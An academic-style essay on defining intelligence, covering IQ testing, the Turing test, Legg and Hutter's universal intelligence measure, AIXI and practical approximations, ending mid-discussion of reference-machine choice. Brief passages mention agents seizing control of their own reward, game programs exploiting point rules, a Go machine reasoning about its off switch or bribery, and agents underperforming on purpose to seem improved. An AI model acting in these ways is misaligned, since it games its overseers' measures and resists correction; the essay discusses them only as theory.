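# Definitions of intelligence: achieving goals, passing benchmarks, and open-ended coordination

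## What a definition of intelligence must do

People usually call someone intelligent who learns quickly, reasons well and copes with unfamiliar problems. Psychologists have tried to measure intelligence in humans for more than a century, biologists look for it in rats and apes, and engineers have been trying to build it into machines since the 1950s, but none of these groups has settled on a definition. Daily life often does not require one, since two teachers can agree that one pupil is brighter than another without agreeing on what brightness is. The definition starts to matter when comparing things as different as a child, a dog and a chess program, because their ranking depends on whether intelligence means success in reaching goals, a good score on some set of tasks, or (a much less familiar idea) a process in which many separate individuals come to work together.

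### Definitions and tests

A definition of intelligence states what intelligence is, whereas a test is a way of detecting it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter explain this difference using a comparison with randomness.

Roughly speaking, mathematicians call an endless sequence of 0s and 1s random if it has no regularity that would let anyone compress it, that is, replace it with a much shorter program that prints it. Nobody can apply this definition directly, because there are endlessly many regularities to rule out. Statisticians therefore run a set of checks, such as whether 0s and 1s appear equally often and whether all possible pairs do. A sequence can pass every check and still not be random. For example, the binary digits of π look patternless on the usual checks, but a short program can print as many of them as one likes.

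If we defined randomness as passing a battery of tests, anyone who knew the tests could build a perfectly regular sequence that counted as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that we should define the concept as strongly and cleanly as possible, accept that the tests will fall short of it, and work on better tests.

They apply the same reasoning to a proposal by the AI researchers Bringsjord and Schimanski, who equated being intelligent with doing very well on every established and validated intelligence test for humans. A machine could get a respectable IQ using only separate routines for shape patterns, number series and verbal analogies, and be nearly useless at anything else. An examiner can safely assume that a human candidate's abilities are not limited in this way.

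The comparison with randomness is limited. Mathematicians have a definition of randomness that doesn't depend on any set of tests, but it is not obvious that intelligence tests all measure one thing. Psychologists have argued about this since they began testing.

### Older attempts

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman set out to measure intelligence before establishing what it was. He compared this to what physicists had done with electricity. In one set of tests, he compared how finely people could discriminate with three of their senses against three separate gradings of their intelligence. This gave nine correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. All nine were positive, with a minimum of 0.25 and an average of 0.38, far too high for chance. Correcting for measurement error raised the average to between 0.54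 and 0.60. Spearman took such a correlation as a sign that both sets of measurements shared a common factor, which he named *g*, for general intelligence. Later testers kept finding that people who do well at one kind of test, such as reasoning, vocabulary or spatial puzzles, tend to do well at the others.

By the 1920s the US Army had tested large numbers of recruits, and people were arguing publicly about the results. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales, even though people have learned to isolate length and weight but not intelligence. A year later, in the same magazine, the psychologist Edwin Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* proposed that "Intelligence is what the tests test." Boring called this definition narrow and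 meant it as a starting point, to stand "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition".

Boring argued that each part of a test battery draws partly on a special ability, such as arithmetic, and partly on a factor common to all the parts. Because the special abilities are unrelated, adding up the parts should cancel them out and leave the common factor. He compared that factor to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, which Boring explained by saying that they had the skill and knowledge they needed but had taken longer than others to acquire it.

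*Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom, 2014) argues that Boring's remark, usually taught to psychology students as an example of a silly definition, may be right, depending on what *g* turns out to be. If *g* is something in the brain that raises all the scores together, different tests can measure the same thing. But if memory, language and spatial skill strengthen each other as a child grows, the scores will correlate without any common cause. *g* is then only a weighted sum of the scores, an index like the Dow Jones average, which does not cause economic growth. A different choice of subtests gives a different index. In that case there is nothing beyond the scores for the tests to measure correctly or incorrectly, and intelligence is whatever they measure. The short paper does not try to establish that abilities do develop this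 way. Its argument does show that Legg and Hutter's distinction is useful only if there is a real common cause or a theorist spells out what the tests ought to be tracking.

In a 1943 paper quoted in *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016), Raymond Cattell divided general ability into two kinds. *Fluid* ability is a general capacity to perceive relations between things, new or old, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. *Crystallized* ability consists of habits of judgement in a particular field, which were built by fluid ability but no longer depend on it. Brown argues from the two men's letters that Cattell took much of this from Donald Hebb, who had been testing patients after brain surgery. One of Hebb's patients, who had lost part of the right temporal lobe, scored well above average on language tests but failed another test completely, so a single intelligence score would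 have hidden the damage. Psychologists still use the distinction. Kovacs and Conway (2019) describe fluid reasoning as solving novel problems where existing skills and knowledge are no help. Testers usually measure it with nonverbal puzzles, such as continuing a row of shapes, and it is statistically almost indistinguishable from *g*.

For machines, Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) offered a game instead of a definition. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator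 would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

Turing himself raised the main objection, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but lose the game because its thinking is very unlike a person's. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can in fact play the game well. Success in the game was therefore supposed to be enough for intelligence, while failure would prove nothing. The philosopher Ned Block challenged the idea that success is enough by pointing out that an impossibly large table of stored answers could also pass, by looking everything up. The game also rewards human weaknesses. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong by a hundred. Legg and Hutter mention a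 real contest in which judges took a human for a machine because the person knew too much about Shakespeare.

### What the definitions share

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some 70 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They range from "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience" to "the ability to solve hard problems". Legg and Hutter identified three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, is related to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments.

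These features are common in the collection but not universal. One psychologist lists faculties (sensation, memory, imagination and so on) without mentioning a goal. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter draw the same features from ten definitions that they chose because they saw a similar perspective in them. They then argue that most of the others fit too, since reasoning, planning and learning all help an agent achieve its goals. That is reasonable, but someone who doubts that intelligence needs a goal will feel that the selection decides the question in advance. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they argue that intelligence without any objective would have no observable consequences. This is a good reason to study goal-seeking intelligence, but it does not show that no other kind exists.

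The *agent* is the system whose intelligence is in question, and the *environment* is everything it exchanges signals with. The agent sends actions to the environment and receives observations and a *reward*, a number that indicates how well it is doing at its goal. Legg and Hutter use a reward because one cannot explain a task in words to a dog or to most programs, but one can reward a dog with a treat.

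They illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guesses are its actions, the coins as they land are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so always guessing "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time. An agent that notices this and switches to "two" will then average 81 cents a round, while one that sticks to "one" will average 18. Nobody has to tell the agent about the bias, which it can notice from how the coins land, or about the goal, which is built into the environment's rule for paying out.

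### Judging a definition

If people can define a word however they like, it is unclear what makes one definition better than another. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced this problem with "probability". He used the term *explication* for replacing a vague everyday concept with one exact enough for science. He thought an explication should be judged by how satisfactory it is, not by whether it is true. By his four criteria, the new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of its uses, exact, fruitful (useful for stating general laws), and as simple as the other three allow. For example, the everyday word "fish" once covered whales. Zoologists replaced that concept with a narrower one, which was less similar to everyday usage but let them say much more about the animals it covered.

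In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) applies Carnap's criteria to six definitions, looking for one that would allow a fair comparison between humans and AI. Chen splits fruitfulness into two questions, whether researchers can test for what the definition describes at reasonable cost and whether the results reflect performance outside the test. For example, Chen applies these questions to Boring's definition, using IQ tests as the tests.

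Chen rates the IQ-test definition low on similarity because it leaves out infants, animals and anyone else who cannot take the test. IQ scores have also risen by 5 to 25 points a generation, and many scholars doubt that intelligence itself has risen that much. The definition is exact, but it would become ambiguous if someone wrote a separate IQ test for machines. It has been very fruitful for humans, but Chen doubts it would be for machines. Programmers have already built systems that only solve IQ problems, and a system whose training data overlapped with the test may outscore one that is better at everything else. Chen concludes that the definition works for human psychology but fails as a universal one. Chen's own proposal, which combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from the predictions, comes out best.

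Most of Chen's points are persuasive, but applying Carnap's criteria takes a lot of judgement. Boring knew that his definition was narrow and accepted this for the sake of rigour. Chen considers the narrowness a more serious loss, and Carnap gives no way to settle the disagreement. On simplicity, Chen counts the many subtests and weightings of an IQ test against the definition, but Carnap meant the form of the definition and its laws, and "what the tests test" is a very short definition. A larger disagreement is over testability, which Chen treats as part of fruitfulness, thereby penalising a definition that nobody can test. Legg and Hutter would say that the fault is in the available tests, not in the concept.

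Chen's question about performance outside the test is close to asking whether the test has what psychologists call *construct validity*, meaning that it measures the property its makers say it measures. Psychologists usually check whether the scores agree with other signs of the property and predict something that matters. Alfred Binet's 1905 test, the first modern intelligence test, had 30 short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and it predicted how children would do at school. It is harder to say what a good score should predict for animals. Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if the answer were number of offspring.

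Two further properties belong to the definition itself. It has *measurability* if some finite procedure can score real systems, or at least rank them. It has *scalability* if it still applies to systems, and can still be used to distinguish between them, as they grow in size, number and ability. IQ is measurable but scales badly. An IQ score gives a person's position relative to other people, with the average set at 100. Such a score stops being informative once some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the abilities of the whole group change every year. It is also unclear who should take the test when the system is a company, or several thousand programs working together.

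### Three families

Under a *goal-directed* definition, a system is intelligent to the degree that it achieves goals given in advance. A delivery robot is intelligent in this sense if it can take parcels to the right doors in any town where it is placed, and the more the towns differ, the more intelligent it is. The most general definition of this kind is Legg and Hutter's own, which adds up an agent's expected reward over every environment a computer could simulate.

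A *benchmark-based* definition fixes a set of tasks and a scoring rule, and equates intelligence, or progress towards it, with the score. A school-leaving exam works this way if cleverness is defined as the marks. Boring's definition is of this kind, and AI researchers now use many sets of scored tasks, including the ARC-AGI puzzles.

An *open-ended* definition locates intelligence in a process that has no goal or endpoint set in advance. In a new settlement, for example, farmers, carters and shopkeepers gradually fit their work to one another's without a plan, while remaining separate people. Weinbaum and Veitas see intelligence in this kind of growing coordination. Nobody gave the settlers a task, so an observer who wants to score them must first decide what to count. Legg and Hutter's collection includes a partly similar idea from the AI researcher Nakashima, who defines intelligence as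 processing information properly but adds that the criteria for "properly" do not exist beforehand and emerge from the processing.

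## Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments

Legg and Hutter condense the definitions they collected into one short definition, under which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Nobody can calculate anything from this yet, because it doesn't specify how wide the range should be, how soon the agent has to succeed, or how to combine a success in one environment with a failure in another. In *Universal Intelligence* they work through these questions and arrive at a formula that gives any agent a single number, its *universal intelligence*.

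### Actions, observations and rewards

The environment first sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one small example the observation is "cold", "warm" or "hot", with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.3, so a good agent learns to do whatever keeps it warm.

Mathematically, the agent is a rule, written π, that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment, written μ, is a similar rule that gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. How the agent works inside makes no difference, so it could be a learning program, a routine that prints the digits of a square root, or a person pressing keys on a keyboard. A company could also count as one agent, provided someone specifies which signals go in and out. Weinbaum and Veitas object that this takes the boundary between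 agent and environment as given.

Besides working without language, rewards keep the goal flexible. If Legg and Hutter had built the goal into the agent, it would only ever have one goal. An agent that always tries to collect reward may have to win at chess in one environment and solve a maze in another, so specifying an environment is enough to set a task. One drawback, also found in tests of animals, is that the agent has to discover both what the task is and how to do it, and a low score doesn't show which of the two went wrong.

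### Why total reward cannot exceed 1

Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round. Another spends its first 80 rounds trying things out, earning 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 a round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Which agent did better depends on how many rounds are counted.

Legg and Hutter see the same issue in the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The adult can do more straight away, but largely because of experience. At the other extreme, blindly trying a vast number of solutions will eventually solve many problems but takes hardly any intelligence. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

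AI researchers usually deal with timing by *discounting*, or shrinking each reward by a fixed factor for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 ten rounds away and about 0.004 at 100 rounds. An agent with this factor plans roughly 20 rounds ahead. For any such limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Someone would also have to choose the factor, and each choice would give a different definition of intelligence.

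Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, however long the interaction lasts. For example, an environment might offer up to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The agent's score in environment μ, written V(π,μ), is then its expected total reward there, which is always between 0 and 1. This removes the free parameter but not the preference about timing. How an environment spreads its rewards over time now determines the preference within that environment, and the overall balance also depends on how much each environment counts.

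The real universe does not seem to have any such limit on reward. Legg and Hutter reply that rewards don't come from the universe. A reward is an interpretation of what has happened, like the pain of touching something hot. Strictly speaking, there should be a third component, a goal system that monitors the environment and rewards the agent, and the limit would apply to that system. The agent must not control the goal system, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. For simplicity, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

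### All computable environments

Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reprogrammed it. To capture this flexibility, Legg and Hutter make the range of environments as wide as they can, including every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They cannot include everything, because most conceivable probability rules have no finite description. No computer could run these as a test, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn. The environments they include can still involve chance. No program can print a typical endless run of coin tosses, but a very short one can calculate that each side has a probability of one half.

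Some critics think the assumption that environments are computable is too strong. Legg and Hutter answer that all known laws of physics are computable, including quantum theory and the laws behind chaotic systems. Even if someone discovered an incomputable process, a computable approximation of the universe would still be very accurate in a huge range of situations.

The worry that the range is too wide is harder to dismiss. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still use the measure to partly ground the term "superintelligence" in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote. But they acknowledge that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong target for anyone who wants systems that are useful in this one. One could narrow the range to tasks of present and future human interest, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the theoretical guarantees.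 Somebody would also have to decide which tasks matter, which is the problem the definition was meant to avoid.

### Weighting by simplicity

Computable environments cannot all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them and any fixed weight, however small, would add up to infinity. Unequal weights also answer an objection from Edmonds, who argued that a "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, under this theorem no method beats any other when results are averaged evenly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter point out that they do not average evenly. This makes the choice of weights very important, and they base it on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

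Intelligence tests depend on this principle. If a question gives the series 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for the first four values of k, and its fifth value is 58. People answer 10 because it follows from a simpler rule, and 10 is scored as correct.

The simplest guess can still be disastrous in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Players get the note if they say "Yes" and lose it otherwise. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying "Yes" every time, but the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that one. Someone not intelligent enough to have spotted the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "Yes" as the intelligent answer, because intelligence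 means doing what is most likely to work given what one knows. They therefore want a measure that rewards the simplest guess on average, which it will do if it gives simple environments more weight.

Legg and Hutter measure how simple an environment is by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has high complexity because no much shorter program can produce it. K(μ) is in effect the length of the shortest description of environment μ on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*, and choosing a different machine can change how agents rank. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

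An environment's complexity does not determine its difficulty. An environment with very complex rules is trivially easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does, while a few short rules can set a very hard problem. The weights depend only on the environment's complexity, because Occam's razor applies to guesses about how the world works.

One can reasonably doubt that the world favours short programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but says the weighting treats "allegedly simple" environments as more likely than "allegedly complex" ones. Legg and Hutter's main defence is that people generally consider it rational to prefer simple explanations. That is a good reason to reward agents for preferring them, but it does not show that the weight should halve with each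 extra bit of program length.

### The formula

Put together, these choices give:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the universal intelligence of agent π. Σ means adding up the expression after it for every computable environment μ that gives a total reward of at most 1. That expression is the agent's expected reward, V(π,μ), multiplied by the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)). The programs are encoded so that the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps Υ(π) between 0 and 1.

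In their shorter paper, Legg and Hutter note that Υ equals the agent's expected reward in a single mixed environment. This works like a lottery that picks environment μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)) and places the agent in it, but the agent is not told which one it is. If the lottery picks no environment, the agent earns nothing.

As a toy example with made-up numbers, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist does fairly well in the first two and badly in the third, while a specialist performs perfectly in the third and fails in the other two.

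| Complexity | Weight | Generalist's reward | Adds to score | Specialist's reward | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.5 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.00098 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.091** | | **0.001** |

The generalist's score is about 93 times the specialist's. With equal weights, their average rewards would be 0.4 and 0.33, so nearly all of the gap comes from the weighting. If the generalist improved its reward in the simplest environment from 0.6 to 0.61, its score would rise by more than the specialist's entire score.

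This is what Legg and Hutter want from a measure of general ability, but it also means skill in complicated environments adds very little to the score. Every ten bits added to the length of the program that simulates an environment divide its weight by about a thousand. A program that simulates chess is much longer than ten bits, and one that simulates a hospital or a law court is longer still.

### From a random agent to AIXI

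Legg and Hutter check the formula against a series of agents that most people would rank in the same order. An agent that picks its actions at random scores lowest, leaving aside agents that try to fail. It still gets some reward, because some environments give reward whatever the agent does, but it cannot exploit even the simplest pattern. Deep Blue also scores very low. It is superb at chess, but chess is a complex environment and so has little weight, and Deep Blue does poorly in nearly all the others.

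Legg and Hutter next consider a simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. Nine times out of ten, it takes the action that has brought the best rewards so far after the current observation, and otherwise acts at random. They argue that it outscores both the random agent and Deep Blue, because almost every environment has some regularity that even this method can exploit.

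An environment with two actions, "up" and "down", and no observations shows the table learner's limits. In round k, the agent receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its action differs from its previous one, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate, but the table learner keeps no record of its previous action. It may even do worse than the random agent, because it tends to repeat whichever action looks better. An agent whose table covers the last two rounds can learn that "up" is rewarded after "down" but not after "up".

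In the playground slide environment, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4) in round k, or climb, for no reward. Once at the top, it slides down in the next round whatever it does and receives a reward of 2^(−k). Over the first two rounds, resting twice gives 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.047, while climbing and then sliding gives 0.25. Memory does not help here. Both table learners look only at the next reward, so they stay at the bottom except when a random action sends them up. An agent that adds its estimates for the next two rewards will climb.

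Longer memories and longer plans would raise scores further in the same way. Legg and Hutter argue informally for this order, saying that each agent generalises the one below it and can therefore adapt to anything the lower one can. But a larger table takes longer to fill, so an agent with more memory could learn more slowly in an environment where the extra memory doesn't help. They concede that it is usually hard to show which of two more complicated agents scores higher. They also don't know where a human would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and Legg and Hutter suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well.

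AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and initially gives each one the probability 2^(−K(μ)), the same weight as in the formula. After every observation and reward, it updates these probabilities and rules out the hypotheses that no longer fit. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. In the up-and-down environment, for example, it would start with hypotheses such as "up always gives a reward" and "changing gives a reward", and would rule out the first after a few rounds. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. Genewein and colleagues explain that it tries something unfamiliar when it expects what it learns to lead to enough reward later, and stops once it is sufficiently sure of its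 surroundings.

No agent has a higher weighted total than AIXI, though some do better in particular environments. A chess program that knows the rules from the start, for example, will do better at chess than an agent that first has to find out what game it is playing. AIXI's top score is less impressive than it sounds, because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. They also cite a proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can, but this turned out to depend on the weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that badly chosen weights can prevent AIXI from ever becoming optimal.

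Nobody can build AIXI, since no program can calculate K in general. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI or another agent like it. Genewein and colleagues count this among the theory's shortcomings, and mention a recent extension to agents that are part of their environment and have to reason about each other.

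### Does intelligence include choosing goals?

Legg and Hutter's agent pursues reward without evaluating whether what it is rewarded for is worth doing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give Legg and Hutter's definition as an example of *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at reaching a given goal. They contrast it with *general intelligence*, the kind people have, which they think includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. They were criticizing an argument that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, which they say relies on both senses of the word, but the distinction matters for any definition of intelligence.

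Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult playing chess with a young child. The adult may decide that the point is for both of them to have a good time, and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up. They also compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to decide which battles matter and may lose one to win the war. Their third example is a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about such a machine assume it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

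The army example is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter than it seems. Giving up a battle to win the war sacrifices a smaller goal for a larger one, just like giving up the small reward for resting in order to go down the slide, but it takes a longer plan. An agent gets credit for this under Υ, as it does for seeing the importance of the off switch.

In the chess game, by contrast, an adult who lets the child win scores lower than one who crushes the child if the environment rewards winning, and higher if it rewards the child's enjoyment. This illustrates Legg and Hutter's point that reward leaves the goal flexible, since a reward can stand for enjoyment as easily as for checkmate. But whoever designs the environment chooses the goal, and the adult gets no credit for working out that enjoyment matters more. Legg and Hutter's other point, that intelligence without any goal would be unobservable,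 doesn't help much here, because the adult does have goals and anyone watching could see them change.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the original AIXI represents only agents that maximise an external reward, and they extend it to agents that value possible histories in other ways. This allows a much greater variety of goals, but the agent is still given its goal and has no way to judge it.

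Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies more directly with the example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which starts to wonder whether it would be better to protect ecosystems. The machine can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips, and by that standard it should normally keep the goal it has. If a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched to ecosystems, and offered 10^17 paperclips in return, it would switch, but only for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström concludes that one can regard all intelligence as instrumental until someone produces a clear counterexample.

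Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, distinguishes the ability to reconsider a goal from a motive to change it. A machine could write excellent papers on ethics and not care about their conclusions. Dung also notes that programmers can train many AI systems to pursue more or less any reward, including a badly specified one. Game-playing programs, for example, have learned to move in circles forever because that collected points. This suggests that a system's skill need not determine its goals in practice, at least in fairly narrow systems. Dung leaves open whether every reward could produce a machine good at a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

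Häggström admits that the paperclip argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent machine could have such a fixed final goal. The argument would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on. Many philosophers accept at least part of this. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that sincerely judging something to be right brings some motivation to do it.

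Dung replies that this second view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine said that killing was wrong and then kept killing, people who hold the view would say that it hadn't really made the judgement, but they wouldn't have to say that it was any less intelligent.

We might well call someone foolish for devoting a brilliant mind to counting grains of sand, but Υ does not measure an agent's choice of goals. A practical reason to accept this limitation is that anyone scoring machines on their goals would first have to settle which goals are good.

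## Whether universal intelligence can be measured

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because the formula uses the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. People can search for shorter programs, but they may never be able to show that none exists, because no procedure can always tell whether a running program will eventually stop. The formula also covers infinitely many environments, many of which never end. Legg and Hutter expected these problems and left it to practical tests to approximate the measure as closely as possible.

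### Drawing environments at random

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid calculating complexity by drawing environments at random. They add random bits until they have a complete program, place the agent in the environment that the program simulates, record the reward and start again. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, which matches the weights in the formula. The match isn't perfect, because an environment's weight comes from every program that simulates it, not just the shortest. The average reward over many draws estimates the agent's score. Sampling saves a great deal of computation. The C-test, an earlier test that did calculate complexities, required running over two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

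Legg and Veness also have to depart from the formula elsewhere. They write the environments in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, and add a ninth that produces a random value. In each round the program can read the agent's past actions, and it prints a reward between −100 and +100 followed by an observation. Some programs never stop, so Legg and Veness discard any that takes more than 1,000 steps in a round, which leaves about 90 per cent. They also can't tell whether a program would keep its total reward below 1, so they drop that rule and count rewards over a fixed number of rounds. They use one random bit to determine whether to reverse the sign of all the rewards, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

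Legg and Veness compared six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. One acts at random. Another tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations. Three use Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward an action will eventually bring after a given observation: a basic version, one that also gives earlier actions credit for a reward, and one that adjusts its own learning rate. The last agent, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in this order from lowest to highest, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI did not rank first, because it learns slowly.

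Genewein and colleagues describe universal intelligence as a continuous score that more computing power and data can in principle raise, given the right algorithms. Legg and Veness saw a similar effect on a small scale, where the MC-AIXI agent's score rose consistently when they let it simulate more futures before each decision. Letting it learn larger models seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

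### Time limits and games

José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe published a related proposal in 2010 for a test that could compare machines, animals and extraterrestrials without favouring humans. It also samples environments, and Legg and Veness took from it the idea of setting a random agent's score at zero. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted an *anytime* test. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber explain in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) that an examiner can stop such a test at any moment and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

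A practical test also has to limit how long the agent may think. Dividing reward by the time used is a bad way to do this, because an agent that presses buttons at random and earns 0.01 in a millisecond scores 10 per second, while a careful agent that earns 0.9 in one second scores only 0.9. Schaul and colleagues call the random kind of agent "hyperactive" and prefer to give every agent the same time budget. The agent chooses how much of the budget to spend on learning, when rewards don't count, before switching irreversibly to an evaluation phase, when they do. If the examiner measured improvement instead, an agent could look intelligent by playing badly on purpose at the start.

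Schaul and colleagues suggest restricting the environments to games. Games have a score, usually end, and range from poker to flight simulators. The examiner would draw them at random from a *game description language*, in which a short text specifies each game's rules. A game's complexity would be the length of that text plus the logarithm of its running time, so doubling the running time would add as much complexity as lengthening the text by one bit. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure can be calculated.

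One objection is that most random games would be pointless. Schaul and colleagues reply that every agent will fail at the impossible ones and any minimally intelligent agent will manage the trivial ones, so the ranking will depend on the interesting games. That seems right given enough time, although a short test might contain hardly any interesting games. A bigger difficulty is that a game's weight depends on the language used to describe it. In one of their own examples, the rules of tic-tac-toe fill two pages in one existing game description language and six lines in another. Each bit saved doubles a game's weight, so tic-tac-toe would count for vastly more in the second language.

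### The choice of reference machine

Universal intelligence has the same problem, because the length of a program depends on the reference machine. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly. The best way to raise an agent's score on that machine would be to work on those environments first.

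The choice of machine can greatly change the weights in the formula for universal intelligence. The formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of 9 bits can change a weight by a factor of 512. Mathematicians often treat the choice as harmless because a programmer can write a translator that lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines never changes any complexity by more than the length of the translator. A few hundred bits make little difference to the complexity of a string of a trillion random digits.

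The toy example of the generalist and the specialist shows how much this matters. With complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits, the generalist scored about 93 times as much as the specialist. Suppose that on another reference machine the same three environments have complexities of 8, 10 and 1 bits, while the agents and their rewards stay the same.

| Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | Adds to generalist's score | Adds to specialist's score |
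|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8 bits | 0.0039 | 0.0023 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.053** | **0.5** |

The specialist now scores more than nine times as much as the generalist.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove that the choice of machine can have much worse effects than this. (They discount future rewards instead of capping the total, but scores still lie between 0 and 1.) Their main tool is a set of weights they call a *dogmatic prior*, which makes AIXI obey an arbitrary policy, or rule for choosing actions. The policy can be any rule that a computer could follow, such as "do nothing".

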